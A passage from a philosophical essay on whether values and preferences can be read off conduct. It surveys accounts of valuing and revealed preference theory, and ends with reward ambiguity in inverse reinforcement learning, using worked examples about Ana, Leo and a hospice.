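Samuel Scheffler's account of valuing combines several of these states. Garthoff's review of Scheffler's 2010 book, *Equality and Tradition*, reports his view that valuing is a distinct attitude that can't be reduced either to desiring something or to believing it valuable. According to Kubala, Scheffler thinks that to value something for its own sake, a person must believe that it is good or worthy, be liable to feel various emotions about it, experience those emotions as merited, and tend to treat facts about it as reasons when deciding what to do. If Ana values compassion in this sense, she believes it is good, gets angry when a nurse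 speaks harshly to a dying man, feels that her anger is merited, and treats a neighbour's illness as a reason to change her evening plans.

Leo meets some of these conditions for heroin. His mood lifts when his dealer rings, and he may leave work early to meet the dealer. But he doesn't believe heroin is good, and his excitement disgusts him. He may well meet all four conditions for sobriety, if he grieves over each relapse, thinks he is right to grieve, and treats tomorrow's clinic appointment as a reason to stay in tonight. On Scheffler's account he would then value sobriety even though he keeps relapsing. Another addict might agree that sobriety is good but feel nothing when he relapses and never consider it when deciding what to do. This second addict would believe sobriety is valuable without valuing it, a distinction that cannot be drawn using Smith's formula.

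Kubala keeps Scheffler's last three conditions and drops the belief condition. He imagines Rafael, who thinks professional sport is a waste of time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, Rafael starts watching matches in pubs and reading about the German players. He is frustrated when Spain score in the final, and he isn't ashamed of his frustration. At first he may not notice that he has come to value football. When someone later asks whether following it is a worthy pursuit, he still says no. Kubala thinks Rafael values football anyway, much as people value trashy television programmes they would never call good.

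Someone might object that Rafael really values the excitement in the city, which he does think worthwhile. Kubala suggests watching what he does after the tournament. If he keeps following matches and caring who wins, he probably values football itself. Others might credit Rafael with an unconscious belief that football is good, but the only reason to do so would be the emotions and motives that Kubala already counts as valuing, so the belief would explain nothing further.

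Kubala's shorter list still excludes Leo's craving, since Leo doesn't feel that his excitement is merited. A cognitivist may reply that experiencing an emotion as merited already involves a kind of judgement. Kubala allows that believing that something is valuable may sometimes consist partly in such an experience. If so, he and Scheffler disagree mainly about how explicit the judgement has to be. Schwitzgebel, in *Desiring, valuing, and believing good* (2012), doubts that there is a sharp line between these attitudes. Valuing one's privacy seems to him to be almost a set of beliefs about it and also a sort of desire for it, and he thinks it takes "an unusual psychological wedge" to separate believing something good from desiring it. Addiction looks like such a wedge, so Leo may be a misleading guide to ordinary valuing, where belief and desire don't have to separate.

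### Values in what people notice

Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, thinks values have much of their influence before a person chooses anything. When someone picks the better of two witty remarks, the choice reveals less about them than their earlier decision to look for witty things to say, without which they would have had neither remark to choose from. Edelman calls such a decision adopting an attentional policy.

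Edelman identifies a person's values with the attentional policies that the person adopts through constitutive judgements, as opposed to instrumental judgements about costs and benefits. A driver's policy of watching the road is not a value in this sense, because the driver adopts it to avoid crashing. Someone who starts being more honest with her friends may also notice benefits, such as closer friendships and unexpected help, but if she comes to think that honesty is part of what a good friendship is, that judgement is constitutive.

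Edelman also proposes ways to tell the two kinds of policy apart. An interviewer can ask why the person follows the policy, and see whether she gives one clear purpose or many reasons that she feels she has only begun to discover. The interviewer can also ask whether she would give up the policy if she could get the same benefits without it, or whether she would gladly leave the task to a clone. The driver would be happy to let a clone watch the road, but the honest friend would want to do the confiding herself. Edelman says these signs almost always agree, though he gives no figures.

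Leo spends much of his day attending to where he can buy heroin, but he would stop searching at once if the drug came by post, so Edelman can say that the search is not one of his values. Ana is a harder case. Her bank makes the hospice payments every month, and she would not mind if someone else set them up. By Edelman's test, the payments look merely instrumental, while visiting her neighbour might express a value, because she would not send a clone in her place. But suppose she would happily send one, provided it comforted her neighbour just as well. She might care more about the neighbour and less about her own part in the visit, which hardly seems to make her less compassionate. Edelman's account suits values that are ways of living better than values that are results a person wants.

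The philosopher Sara Aronowitz goes further and argues that a value someone has rejected can survive in the way they divide up possibilities. In her example, Masha grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. She values a secular life in what she says, feels and chooses. Yet when she plans lunch, she still asks whether to have meat or dairy, and she still divides her days at sunset. If she asked instead whether to have something spicy, she might eat a different lunch. Aronowitz holds that Masha still values part of her former life.

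Her argument uses a model from reinforcement learning, in which a creature or program uses a reward signal to learn which acts to take in which situations. To do this, it first needs a state space, which divides the world into situations and possible acts. A robot that gets reward for escaping hedge mazes might need only a rough floor plan, while one that trims the hedges has to represent their height. Someone who saw only these two state spaces could guess which robot had which job. But if a designer chose each state space because it gave the best results for that job, after allowing for the computation it required, then the state space only reflects the robot's goal and isn't part of it.

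People get their state spaces from many other sources. Gerwien and von Stutterheim (2018) showed French and German speakers videos and asked them to press a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to mark a new event when a moving figure changed direction, where French tends to use a new verb. Other divisions come from a person's own past, and keeping them all in line with the person's current goals would take a lot of thought. Aronowitz infers that the human state space contains information about values that nobody could derive from a person's present rewards, and concludes that the state space partly constitutes the person's valuing. On her view, Masha is ambivalent and could become consistent by either planning her meals differently or reconsidering the old rules.

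The last step is the weakest. The experiment is evidence that people's divisions have sources other than their present goals, but it doesn't show that those divisions are values. Aronowitz also says she knows of no attempt to test whether past values persist in this way. And divisions can preserve things that were never values. Years after his last dose, Leo might still divide his city into streets where he can buy heroin and streets where he can't. If he never valued heroin, this division is a trace of an old craving, and Aronowitz needs a way to tell it apart from Masha's.

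### Values that people can be wrong about

If valuing is believing something good, people who know what they believe also know what they value. John Wentworth and David Lorell, writing on LessWrong in 2024, think that people often don't know their own values. Their evidence is partly how people talk. People say "I thought I wanted X" after trying it and finding it dull, or are embarrassed by what they took to be the highest purpose of life as teenagers. Someone who says she thought her keys were on the table implies that the keys were somewhere, whatever she thought. Wentworth and Lorell interpret "I thought I wanted X" similarly, as a report that the speaker was mistaken about her own values and has corrected her belief.

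On their account, people correct such beliefs using reward as evidence, where reward is roughly the brain's signals that something is good or bad. Reward is only evidence, though, and can mislead. Wentworth's example is escamoles, a Mexican dish of ant larvae. He feels disgust at the thought of eating it, but he knows that people have a built-in aversion to putting insects in their mouths. That aversion would explain his disgust whatever he valued, so he takes the disgust as weak evidence about his values. Leo can reason the same way about heroin. The drug acts directly on his brain, so he can learn little about what he values from the rush.

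In a comment under the post, Wentworth explained that he was describing how the brain represents values, and that the values themselves might not exist. Another commenter found this strange, arguing that someone who tries X and is disappointed has learned about X, not about her values, and that if she later turns against something she once cared about, her values have changed. Wine maturing in a barrel, the commenter wrote, "is not becoming what it always was". Elsewhere, Wentworth compared values to an apple in a computer-generated video. The apple isn't real, but a viewer can still learn about it and predict that a spot on it will be there a minute later. If half the screen goes blue, she will think that the television is faulty, not that half the apple has turned blue.

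The commenter replied by asking what could make her right about that, given that there is no apple. He imagined someone who loves singing but finds it meaningless when he is ill. The illness may be distorting his reward signals, or he may value singing only when he is healthy. Both descriptions fit every reward he will ever receive, so further rewards could not decide between them. Likewise, Leo's rewards cannot settle whether the rush from heroin is interference or part of what he values. This objection shows that Wentworth and Lorell need a way to decide which influences count as interference, though it does not show that values are unreal. Leo presumably decides by thinking about whether heroin is worth wanting, which is the kind of judgement that Smith started from.

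### Infants and animals

A dog waits by the gate for its owner, and a baby reaches for her mother. Both seem to care about someone, but neither seems to judge that anything is good. If they have values, a value cannot be a judgement. These examples are equally a problem for Lewis's view that to value something is to desire to desire it, because a dog presumably has no desires about its own desires.

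Frankfurt would answer that such creatures have desires but take no position on them. He used the term "wanton" for anyone with no higher-order desires about which desire to act on, including animals and very young children. A cognitivist can therefore say that the dog is attached to its owner without valuing anything. Leo, unlike the dog, can oppose his own craving, so the distinction is real even if it may seem to settle the question by definition.

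A cognitivist could instead count simpler states as judgements. Perhaps the baby's delight presents her mother to her as good, before she has any concept of goodness. But a cognitivist who says this has to be careful about Leo, whose craving might present heroin to him as good in the same way. Berridge's distinction between "wanting" and "liking" may help. "Wanting" in his technical sense can drive action even when nothing about its object seems desirable, so Leo's craving need not present heroin as good. Even so, Frankfurt's answer seems better for a cognitivist, because a feeling that a baby can have is very different from the conceptions that Kluckhohn had in mind. A cognitivist who accepts Frankfurt's answer still has to explain how children's attachments turn into values as they learn to reflect on them.

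### Judgements that never move anyone

A different worry is that a value judgement may not move anyone to act. Smith takes an example from Philippa Foot, the rule of etiquette that a letter written in the third person should be answered in the third person. Someone can know this rule and not care about it, which Smith describes as recognising the norm without embracing it. If value judgements are like this, a person could judge all her life that compassion is good and never act on that judgement, and it would be natural to suspect that desire alone motivates the people who do act.

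Smith replies that people deliberate by judging which of their options are desirable. If someone could coherently think "this is desirable, but so what?", deliberation would never lead to action. Adding a separate desire to do what is desirable doesn't help, because how deliberation produces that desire would also need explaining. Smith concludes that anyone who judges an option desirable either has some motive to take it or is irrational. The motive need not be strong enough to make them act, so Leo, who resists his craving but gives in, is not a counterexample.

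The phrase "or is irrational" could excuse any failure, much as Schwitzgebel's appeal to abnormal conditions could. Smith accepts that tiredness, illness or despair can stop a judgement from motivating someone. He adds that such conditions also stop people from drawing ordinary inferences, which an observer can check. If Ana is too exhausted to follow a simple argument, it is more plausible that exhaustion has also kept her compassion from motivating her.

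Smith thought that moral values are especially closely connected with reason. The citizens who defended Leningrad could accept that they would have loved Berlin if they had grown up there. But someone who cares about justice, he argued, cannot put that down to upbringing in the same way and still make sense of disapproving of people who don't care about it. Simon Blackburn called the hope of proving nasty people unreasonable philosophers' "holy grail", and thought that morality's hold on people depends on desires that have to be taken for granted. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) rejects his earlier answer to whether reason can criticise what people desire for its own sake, and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

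His argument from deliberation does not depend on the special status of morality. But it applies only to judgements people make to decide what to do, and many beliefs about what is good, such as Ana's high opinion of the sagas, never come up in a decision. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that valuing something is just believing it valuable. It does not refute Scheffler, who requires that the person also treat what she values as a source of reasons, or Kluckhohn, who required a conception to influence what people select.

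### What is valid and what exists

Martin and Lembo object to the concept of values itself. Earlier sociologists had said that people place value on things, as an apple picker does on apples. Martin and Lembo argue that the sociologist Talcott Parsons helped turn this into the idea that values exist in addition to people and objects, and explain what people do. In his theory, shared values were the highest controlling part of a society and shaped conduct through its institutions and through individual personality. A value therefore had to be both a valid principle that people ought to follow and something in people that causes what they do.

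Some of the sociologists who later split the concept made values so abstract that almost any act could fit them. Martin and Lembo compare these values to proverbs such as "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost", one of which will suit any decision. Others looked for values in individual tendencies, such as how highly someone rates pleasure or security. These tendencies may predict behaviour better, but they have no authority over other people, since few people mind if a neighbour cares more about pleasure than they do.

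A cognitivist can reply that a person can hold a value whether or not the value is valid. There is a fact about whether one of Myrdal's landowners believed that honesty bound him, even if nothing binds anyone. Whether honesty really binds everyone is a separate question, for ethics. Similarly, a student's belief in a theorem can explain what she writes in an exam, whether or not the theorem is true.

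This answers the charge of confusion, but not the complaint that such beliefs explain too little. The landowners' belief in honesty did not stop them cheating Black people. One might say that the landowners switched it off for people outside their own group, but Martin and Lembo reply that they might have switched it off for some white people too. An observer could then say what the value was only by listing the people they treated honestly, but the value was supposed to explain that treatment. A cognitivist does better to look for other effects, such as what made the landowners ashamed or whom they thought they had wronged. If there were no such effects, Scheffler would not say that they valued honesty.

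Martin and Lembo's proposal to speak of interests fits several of the accounts above. They describe an interest as a relation in which a person attends to something, cares about it and invests part of herself in it. Edelman also makes attention central, and Kubala allows people to value what they don't believe to be good. But Leo attends to heroin constantly, and much of his life is invested in it. If sociologists replaced "value" with "interest", his craving might count as an interest, just as his wish to be clean does, and sociologists would need another word to distinguish the two.

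## What do choices show about preferences?

Someone who knew only what Leo buys would conclude that he prefers heroin to the food, rent and bus fares he could have bought with the same money. Revealed preference economists infer preferences this way, by comparing what a person chose with what else they could have chosen. A preference involves much less than a value, so it should be easier to identify from conduct. If choices alone cannot show even how someone ranks their options, they are unlikely to show what that person thinks is worth living by.

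### From Samuelson to Afriat

The American economist Paul Samuelson began this tradition in 1938. At the time, economists explained what people buy by supposing that every consumer ranks bundles of goods. They wrote the ranking as a utility function, which gives a higher number to a bundle the consumer likes better. Nobody knew how to measure utility, and Samuelson thought this left economics on weak foundations. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how Samuelson tried to derive the restrictions on demand that utility theory implied from observable choices, without mentioning preference or utility.

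Economists now call Samuelson's main tool the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose a buyer takes bundle x when she could have afforded a different bundle y. Under the axiom, she will never take y when she can afford x. In symbols, if she buys x at prices p and y at prices q, then p·y ≤ p·x implies q·x > q·y, where p·y is what y costs at prices p.

Suppose Ana buys only bread and cheese. In the first week a loaf costs 1 pound and a cheese costs 2, and she buys four loaves and one cheese, the bundle A = (4,1). In the second week the prices are swapped and she buys B = (1,4). She spends 6 pounds each week, when the other bundle would have cost 9. Her choices are consistent, because she never chose one bundle when the same money would have bought the other. If she instead buys B in the first week and A in the second, she spends 9 pounds each time, when the other bundle would have cost only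 6. She has then chosen B over A in the first week and A over B in the second, which violates the axiom.

Because the weak axiom compares only two bundles at a time, it can miss a longer circle. Suppose Ana buys one jar a week and always pays 2 pounds for it. She buys jam when honey costs 1 pound and marmalade 3, honey when marmalade costs 1 and jam 3, and marmalade when jam costs 1 and honey 3. No two of these purchases conflict, but together they put jam above honey, honey above marmalade and marmalade above jam, which no ranking can do. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a strong axiom that excludes circles of any length. He showed that it has exactly the same implications for demand as the theory that consumers maximise utility.

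The weak axiom had left out one of those implications. Suppose a consumer always receives just enough extra money to make up for a rise in price. According to utility theory, a tiny rise in the price of jam then changes her demand for honey at the same rate as a tiny rise in the price of honey changes her demand for jam. With three or more goods, the weak axiom does not guarantee that these rates are equal. Beck notes that in 1938 Samuelson could not see that this mattered, and that in 1950, after Houthakker's proof, Samuelson said he had always wanted a theory with all the implications of utility theory. By then the attempt to get rid of utility was turning into a method for deriving utility functions from choices.

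Sydney Afriat completed the method in 1967 by showing how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases, which is all that anybody ever has. Call the prices at purchase i p_i and the bundle x_i. Afriat's method is to look for a utility number u_i and a positive number λ_i for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases i and j

u_j ≤ u_i + λ_i p_i·(x_j − x_i).

One can think of λ_i as the utility that another pound would have brought the buyer at purchase i. The inequality then means that the utility of x_j can exceed that of x_i by no more than the utility she would have got from the difference in cost. Such numbers exist exactly when the purchases satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference, a version of Houthakker's axiom that allows for indifference. If they exist, the observer can construct a utility function that the buyer's purchases maximise by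 giving each bundle x the smallest of the values u_i + λ_i p_i·(x − x_i).

When Ana's purchases are consistent, the bundle she didn't buy would have cost 3 pounds more each time. With both λs set to 1, the inequalities become u_B ≤ u_A + 3 and u_A ≤ u_B + 3. Both hold if the utilities of A and B are 1 and 3, 3 and 1, or 1 and 1, so the same purchases are compatible with Ana preferring B, preferring A or being indifferent. If she swaps the purchases, the inequalities require each bundle to be worse than the other, which is impossible for any positive λs.

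So a consistent record need not identify a preference, though one more shopping trip might help. When bread and cheese both cost a pound, A and B cost 5 pounds each. If Ana took A then, B could be no better than A, which rules out utilities of 1 and 3 but still allows 1 and 1. If she took A when it cost slightly more than B, that would rule out indifference as well. An experimenter who sets the prices can therefore learn much more than someone who collects receipts. Dietrich and List accept that exactly one ordering fits a person's dispositions to choose among some options in the ideal case, where there is no risk and the dispositions meet all the standard conditions.

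Real buyers often violate the axioms, and economists then measure how badly. In the swapped example, the conflict disappears only if we assume Ana could have bought each bundle for two thirds of what she spent, as if she had wasted a third of her money. Banzhaf (2026) uses a measure of this kind to bring survey answers as close as possible to a consistent ranking, and estimates bounds on the value of ecological improvements. This approach treats departures from the axiom as errors. Some are, but people can also break the axiom knowingly.

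### The polite guest

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, described a dinner guest who likes large apples and takes the largest at home. When his host offers a large, a medium and a small apple, he politely takes the medium one. If the large apple has gone before the bowl reaches him, he takes the small one. He therefore chooses medium over small in the first case and small over medium in the second. These choices violate what decision theorists call contraction consistency, the rule that someone who picks an option from a menu should still pick it from a smaller menu that includes it. No single ranking of the apples fits both choices, although he has not changed his mind about anything.

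In another of Sen's examples, a man accepts when a slight acquaintance invites him home for tea. He would have declined if the acquaintance had offered him a choice of tea or cocaine. He likes tea equally in both cases, but he learns something about his host from the offer of cocaine. In the apple example, the selection in the bowl affects which apple it would be greedy for the guest to take, but he learns nothing from it.

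An economist can restore consistency by describing the options more fully. "The medium apple when a larger one is left" and "the medium apple when it is the largest" become different options, which the guest can rank in either order. But somebody determined to save the axiom could do this with any two conflicting choices. Ana's swapped purchases would be consistent if cheese in the first week and cheese in the second were different goods. Then no purchase could count against the theory, and we could learn nothing from her choices except what she chose.

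Dietrich and List use the guest to argue that choices alone don't establish why someone made them. He might have a complicated preference about apples in company, he might follow a norm of politeness, or he might want his host to think well of him. All three explanations fit what he did at the table, but his truthful account of his reasons would differ in each case, and so might his choices elsewhere. Someone who wanted only approval might take the large apple as soon as the host left the room. Better choice data can therefore separate some of the explanations, but the observer has to think of them first. Someone who had never heard of politeness would not get the idea from a list of apples taken and left.

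### What Sam thought she was eating

Beck illustrates the argument from belief with Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who concluded that she prefers wasabi to an empty spoon would expect her to do it again. But once Sam knows what is in the bowl, she will leave it alone, though her preferences have not changed. Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so an observer who knows only the choice cannot infer the preference.

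Peter Geach and Roderick Chisholm made the general point in 1957, against behaviourists who wanted to define beliefs by what people do. A man who believes it is about to rain will take an umbrella if he wants to stay dry, but may leave it at home if he wants to get wet. Ryle had faced the same difficulty in his account of vanity. In 2000 Daniel Hausman used the argument against revealed preference in game theory, where a player's move plainly depends on what she expects the others to do. The problem is harder to see in consumer theory, because economists usually assume that buyers know everything relevant about the goods.

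A behaviourist might hope to infer both beliefs and preferences from choices. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that if a person's preferences among bets obey certain axioms, an observer can derive both the probabilities she gives to events and the utilities she gives to outcomes. If Ana chooses a bet that pays 10 pounds if it rains tomorrow over one that pays 10 pounds if it stays dry, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. But if her roof leaks and she would need the money much more in the rain, she might choose the same bet while expecting dry weather. To infer her belief from her bet, the observer has to assume that 10 pounds is worth the same to her in any weather, which is already an assumption about what she wants.

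Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, makes a smaller concession. She accepts that economists need to know some of what people believe, but only to describe their options correctly. If an economist describes Sam as choosing a spoonful of what she took to be avocado, he can reasonably forecast what she will do next time without saying anything about what moved her. Beck quotes two conditions from Thoma for a good description. It should match what the person believes about her options, provided those beliefs are consistent, and it should include any feature that would change her choice in some situation if she believed it was present rather than absent.

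Beck objects to the second condition. If learning that the cream is wasabi changes Sam's choice, but learning that it came in a blue tub does not, the obvious explanation is that her preferences depend on what the cream is and not on the color of its tub. Other philosophers have already proposed describing options by whatever features a person's preferences depend on. Beck thinks Thoma is asking for the same information in different words.

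A behaviourist could reply that an experimenter can find out which features matter by telling different people different things about the cream and watching who eats it, without asking why. If the two proposals really call for the same information, she could just as well say that talk of preferences is the relabelling. But Guala (2019), in *Preferences*, thinks that a behaviourist who includes beliefs in the circumstances of a choice has brought back the psychological concepts she set out to eliminate. Thoma can accept this, because she never wanted to eliminate those concepts everywhere. An observer who hopes to learn about someone from conduct alone cannot accept it, since nothing about the spoon or the bowl shows what Sam thought was in the bowl.

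### Can a choice explain itself?

A diner who is asked why he ordered the falafel may say that he prefers vegetarian food. If preferring something is the same as choosing it, his answer means that he chose the falafel because he chose it. Economists regularly cite preferences as causes of what people do, but a preference that is the same thing as a choice can't cause that choice, because nothing can cause itself. Beck calls this the argument from causality.

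However, tonight's order is only one choice, and a preference is a pattern of many. In 1949 the economist Ian Little compared an explanation from revealed preference to a map of England, which he thought explains the terrain even though the mapmaker has only the terrain to go on. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, develops this sort of answer further. She thinks the objection relies on a theory of explanation that behaviourists ought to reject in favour of a unificationist one, on which people explain things by bringing many facts under a few patterns. On that theory, an economist who shows that this week's shopping fits the same utility function as last year's has explained something about this week's shopping. Such an explanation may still be incomplete, just as a map shows where a river goes next but not why there is a river.

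Some philosophers have tried to use the interventionist account of causation to let behaviourists appeal to causes too. On this account, one thing causes another if some possible intervention on the first alone would change the second. One choice can cause another in this sense. For example, a cook who had not chosen to turn on the gas would not have chosen to light it. But behaviourists need the choices that make up a preference to cause one another.

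Beck tests the idea on the independence axiom of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. According to this axiom, a person prefers lottery L to lottery L′ exactly when she also prefers a chance p of L to the same chance of L′, with the same third lottery otherwise. So someone who prefers coffee to tea should also prefer a bet that gives her coffee if a coin lands heads to one that gives her tea if it lands heads, where both give her nothing on tails. A behaviourist who wants a causal explanation would say that choosing coffee makes her choose the bet on coffee. Beck asks what would happen if somebody changed only the first choice, without changing whatever in her produces her choices. He mentions a scene in the Marx Brothers' film *Duck Soup* in which a lemonade seller keeps reaching for his own hat and finding another one in his hand. If a trickster got a cup of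 tea into her hand in the same way, she would still bet on coffee. Something in her produces both choices, and the first does not cause the second.

A behaviourist could insist that a real change to the first choice would also change whatever lay behind it. Beck asks how this differs from functionalism, and it is hard to see a difference. His argument is convincing against anyone who holds that preferences are both patterns of choice and causes of choice. It doesn't count against the map, because someone who explains by unification does not claim that one part of the map causes another.

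### Mindless economics

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer left the causes of choices to other researchers. They defended "mindless economics" after some of their colleagues had begun to scan people's brains during experiments on choice. They argued that economists and psychologists ask different questions, and that no brain scan can refute an economic model, because the model contains no claims about the brain. A preference in such a model summarises choices. Suppose two economists disagree about whether people give to hospices out of pity or habit, but agree about everything those people would do if the tax on donations changed. The two would give the government the same advice, and Gul and Pesendorfer would regard them as having the same theory.

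Dietrich and List agree that economists should not turn the theory of choice into a theory of brain processes, but they think Gul and Pesendorfer have confused the brain with the mind. Someone can believe that people have preferences without reducing those preferences to patterns of nerve cells. And as in their examples of pots and fossils, a theory can be about more than the evidence for it. The two economists agree about taxes but may still disagree about what people will do if the hospice gets a bad reputation, and about what the donors would say if asked. Gul and Pesendorfer would count only the first disagreement as a difference between the theories, because it concerns choices.

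Dietrich and List argue from ordinary scientific practice that preferences are real. Physicists believe in quarks because their best theory could not be true without them, and they would need some special reason to accept the theory but reject the quarks. The best economic theories of individual choice contain something that plays the part of preferences and something that plays the part of beliefs. If economics is a normal science, economists should provisionally take these to be real too. Gul and Pesendorfer could object that whatever plays the part of preferences is real, but is only a pattern of choices. Dietrich and List reply that the role of preferences is to motivate action, and that filling this role is at least a good sign of being a mental state. Their argument therefore relies on something close to functionalism. It also proves less than it may seem to about any particular buyer,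 because even if Ana has a real preference between A and B, we cannot tell from her receipts which one she prefers.

They also see no reason to require, as Gul and Pesendorfer do, that a good theory should ideally show people maximising something. Herbert Simon suggested that people often "satisfice", or take the first option that is good enough. If Ana shops like this, she might take bundle A over B because A was nearer the door, and her choice would not reveal a ranking of the two. Economists cannot settle whether people maximise by deciding what form their theories should take.

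Okasha (2015) thinks that the right interpretation of utilities and degrees of belief depends on the purpose. For describing what people do, he prefers to treat them as psychologically real. For advising people on what they ought to do, he argues, decision theorists need to treat them as merely representing a person's preferences. This gives behaviourists a place in economics, but it does not help anyone find out what Ana actually prefers.

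### Coffee, tea and what lies behind them

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends behaviourism about preferences without sharing Gul and Pesendorfer's suspicion of the mind. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, though she has both in her kitchen. Her flatmate can easily explain the change. Thoma prefers the taste of coffee, but on the second day she had an important meeting and wanted to stay calm.

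Anyone who wants to put this into a model of consistent choice has to describe the options in much more detail. "Coffee" and "tea" aren't enough, because she chose each over the other. The outcomes have to include how much caffeine is in the cup and whether she has a meeting. To cover other mornings, they might also need to include how nice the tea is, whether the milk is running out, and whether she wants to impress a tea drinker in the kitchen. The model then ranks these detailed outcomes. Thoma doubts that people have attitudes to anything so detailed. On a quiet morning, the person in the example drinks coffee because she likes it, without forming a view about coffee on days with no meeting and enough milk. A mentalist who treats the model's rankings as states of mind has to credit her with many attitudes she never formed.

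She recommends treating the ranking as a summary of what a person does or would do, and using it to work out the simpler attitudes behind it, such as liking the taste of coffee. Treating it as a summary also requires no assumption about how people decide, which they do in many ways, from impulse and habit to long deliberation. Experimenters have even applied the theory to rats and pigeons.

This behaviourism is much more modest than Adler's or Skinner's. Thoma thinks that people have likes and wants, and that these explain what they choose. She denies only that the preferences in an economist's model are among them. A value such as compassion is more like these simple attitudes than like the model's elaborate rankings, since Ana can value compassion without a view about every possible combination of neighbour, illness and weather. So even if Thoma is right about preferences, it does not follow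 that values are patterns of choice.

Beck replies that a mentalist does not have to attribute thousands of conscious attitudes to anyone. A person's preference could be the whole mechanism that leads her to choose coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings, whether or not she is aware of it. A functionalist can say this without knowing how the mechanism works. That seems right, and it gives the functionalist most of the generality that Thoma wanted for the behaviourist.

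Beck's next argument is less successful. Suppose that someone watches her only on quiet days and concludes that she always ranks coffee above tea. Beck says this is adequate as a summary of her choices so far but false as a claim about the mechanism behind them, because that mechanism would lead her to choose tea before a meeting. Beck concludes that the mentalist says something substantial about her that the behaviourist does not. But Thoma allows preferences to depend on what a person would choose as well as on what they have chosen. What she would do before a meeting is then part of the pattern, so a behaviourist like Thoma can also say that the observer was wrong.

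Hausman's better objection to this version is that nobody has made a hypothetical choice. To say that someone would choose tea before a meeting is to say that she is now disposed to choose tea if she believes a meeting is coming. For Hausman, a disposition to choose that depends on a belief is already a mental preference.

Guala argues that preferences are dispositions, rather than patterns of behaviour or mental states, and that these dispositions depend on beliefs and can have many different causal bases. A wine glass and a biscuit are both brittle, though for different reasons. Similarly, a person and a committee might both be disposed to choose the cheaper of two suppliers, though the person may have thought about it and the committee may simply have counted votes. Guala thinks economists are so reluctant to say what preferences are because they can use the disposition without knowing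 its causal basis.

His view fits the practice of economics well, but it requires an observer to find out more. Beck borrows from Guala the example of two neighbours, Tony and Vince, neither of whom helps to organise the Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give any money, and he is sorry the fair won't take place. Vince hates Christmas fairs and would give nothing even if everyone else did. A behaviourist can describe this difference in terms of context and choice, since Tony would contribute in a street where he expected others to. But expectations are then part of the context, and an observer can't see those either. If the other neighbours started giving and Tony joined in, his conduct would distinguish him from Vince. Until then, the best evidence of the difference is Tony's regret about the fair. Beck thinks the behaviourist has no simple explanation of why this regret should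 be evidence at all, whereas for a mentalist it is a clue to what Tony's preference depends on.

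## Can the same conduct be explained by different values?

Tony and Vince both stay away from the Christmas fair, but they would behave differently on a street where the neighbours gave money. An observer who knew what each of them would do in every possible situation could therefore tell them apart. But economists and computer scientists have found cases in which two people could act alike in every situation and still want different things.

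### A bet on the rain

An observer can infer Ana's beliefs from her bets only by assuming, as Savage did, that money is worth the same to her in any weather. Her bets can't show whether that is true. Suppose she doesn't mind whether she gets a ticket that pays 10 pounds if it rains tomorrow or one that pays 10 pounds if it stays dry. She might value money equally in any weather and think rain has a probability of 1/2. But she might think its probability is only 1/3, and find money twice as useful on a wet day, when she has to take taxis. The rain ticket is then worth 1/3 × 2 to her and the dry ticket 2/3 × 1, which are equal. If p is the probability she gives to rain, and 10 pounds is worth u_r to her in the rain and u_d in dry weather, her indifference shows only that

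p·u_r = (1 − p)·u_d.

Any probability between 0 and 1 satisfies this equation for some ratio of u_r to u_d. More bets of the same kind can't distinguish the two accounts, because both give the same weight to a pound paid in the rain relative to a pound paid in the dry. New information can't distinguish them either. Suppose Ana sees a forecast that appears three times as often before wet days as before dry ones. Her odds on rain triple, from 1:1 to 3:1 on the first account and from 1:2 to 3:2 on the second. The second account also counts wet-day money double, which turns 3:2 into 3:1, so she will bet the same way on both accounts.

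It is similarly unclear how compassionate Ana is. She may be fairly sure that her 50 pounds a month comforts the dying, and care moderately about their comfort. Or she may doubt that it does much, but care so deeply that a small chance of helping seems worth the money.

### Does Ana value the visit or the arrival?

Many choices affect what a person can choose later. Researchers often model a series of such choices as a Markov decision process. At each step the person is in a state s and takes an action a, which leads to a new state s′ with some probability. A reward function r(s,a) gives a number for how good that action is in that state by the person's own standards. "Reward" here need not mean money, pleasure or anything that would strengthen a habit. Later rewards count less, because a reward's weight is multiplied by a discount factor β, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. A policy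 specifies what the person does in every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

Economists who infer rewards from people's choices call their field dynamic discrete choice, and computer scientists call theirs inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both and find that they have arrived at nearly the same mathematics. Both fields face a problem that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and replace r(s,a) by

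r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + βE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where E[Φ(s′)] is the average of Φ over the states that might come next. The best policy stays the same, because the additions cancel. On the first step the person gains β times the Φ of the second state, on average, and on the second step she loses the same amount. Once all the steps are added up, only −Φ of the starting state remains, and nothing she does can change where she started.

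Suppose Ana starts volunteering at the hospice. At each step she is either at home or at the hospice, and she can stay or go to the other place. Let β be 1/2, let Φ be 0 at home and 4 at the hospice, and let r be as follows.

| Where Ana is | What she does | r | r′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Stays | 0 | 0 |
| Home | Goes to the hospice | −1 | 1 |
| Hospice | Stays | 2 | 0 |
| Hospice | Goes home | 0 | −4 |

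Under r, the bus ride is a nuisance and time with the patients is good. If Ana starts at home, going to the hospice and staying there is worth −1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1, more than any other plan. Under r′, setting out is worth 1, time with the patients is worth 0, and leaving is very bad. Her best plan is again to go and stay, and it is again worth 1. Yet most people would say that Ana values being with the patients only under r.

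An economist might say the two versions of Ana differ only in how their values are written down, since from a given starting point both rank every whole course of action in the same order. A cognitivist would reply that they differ in what they find good about those courses of action.

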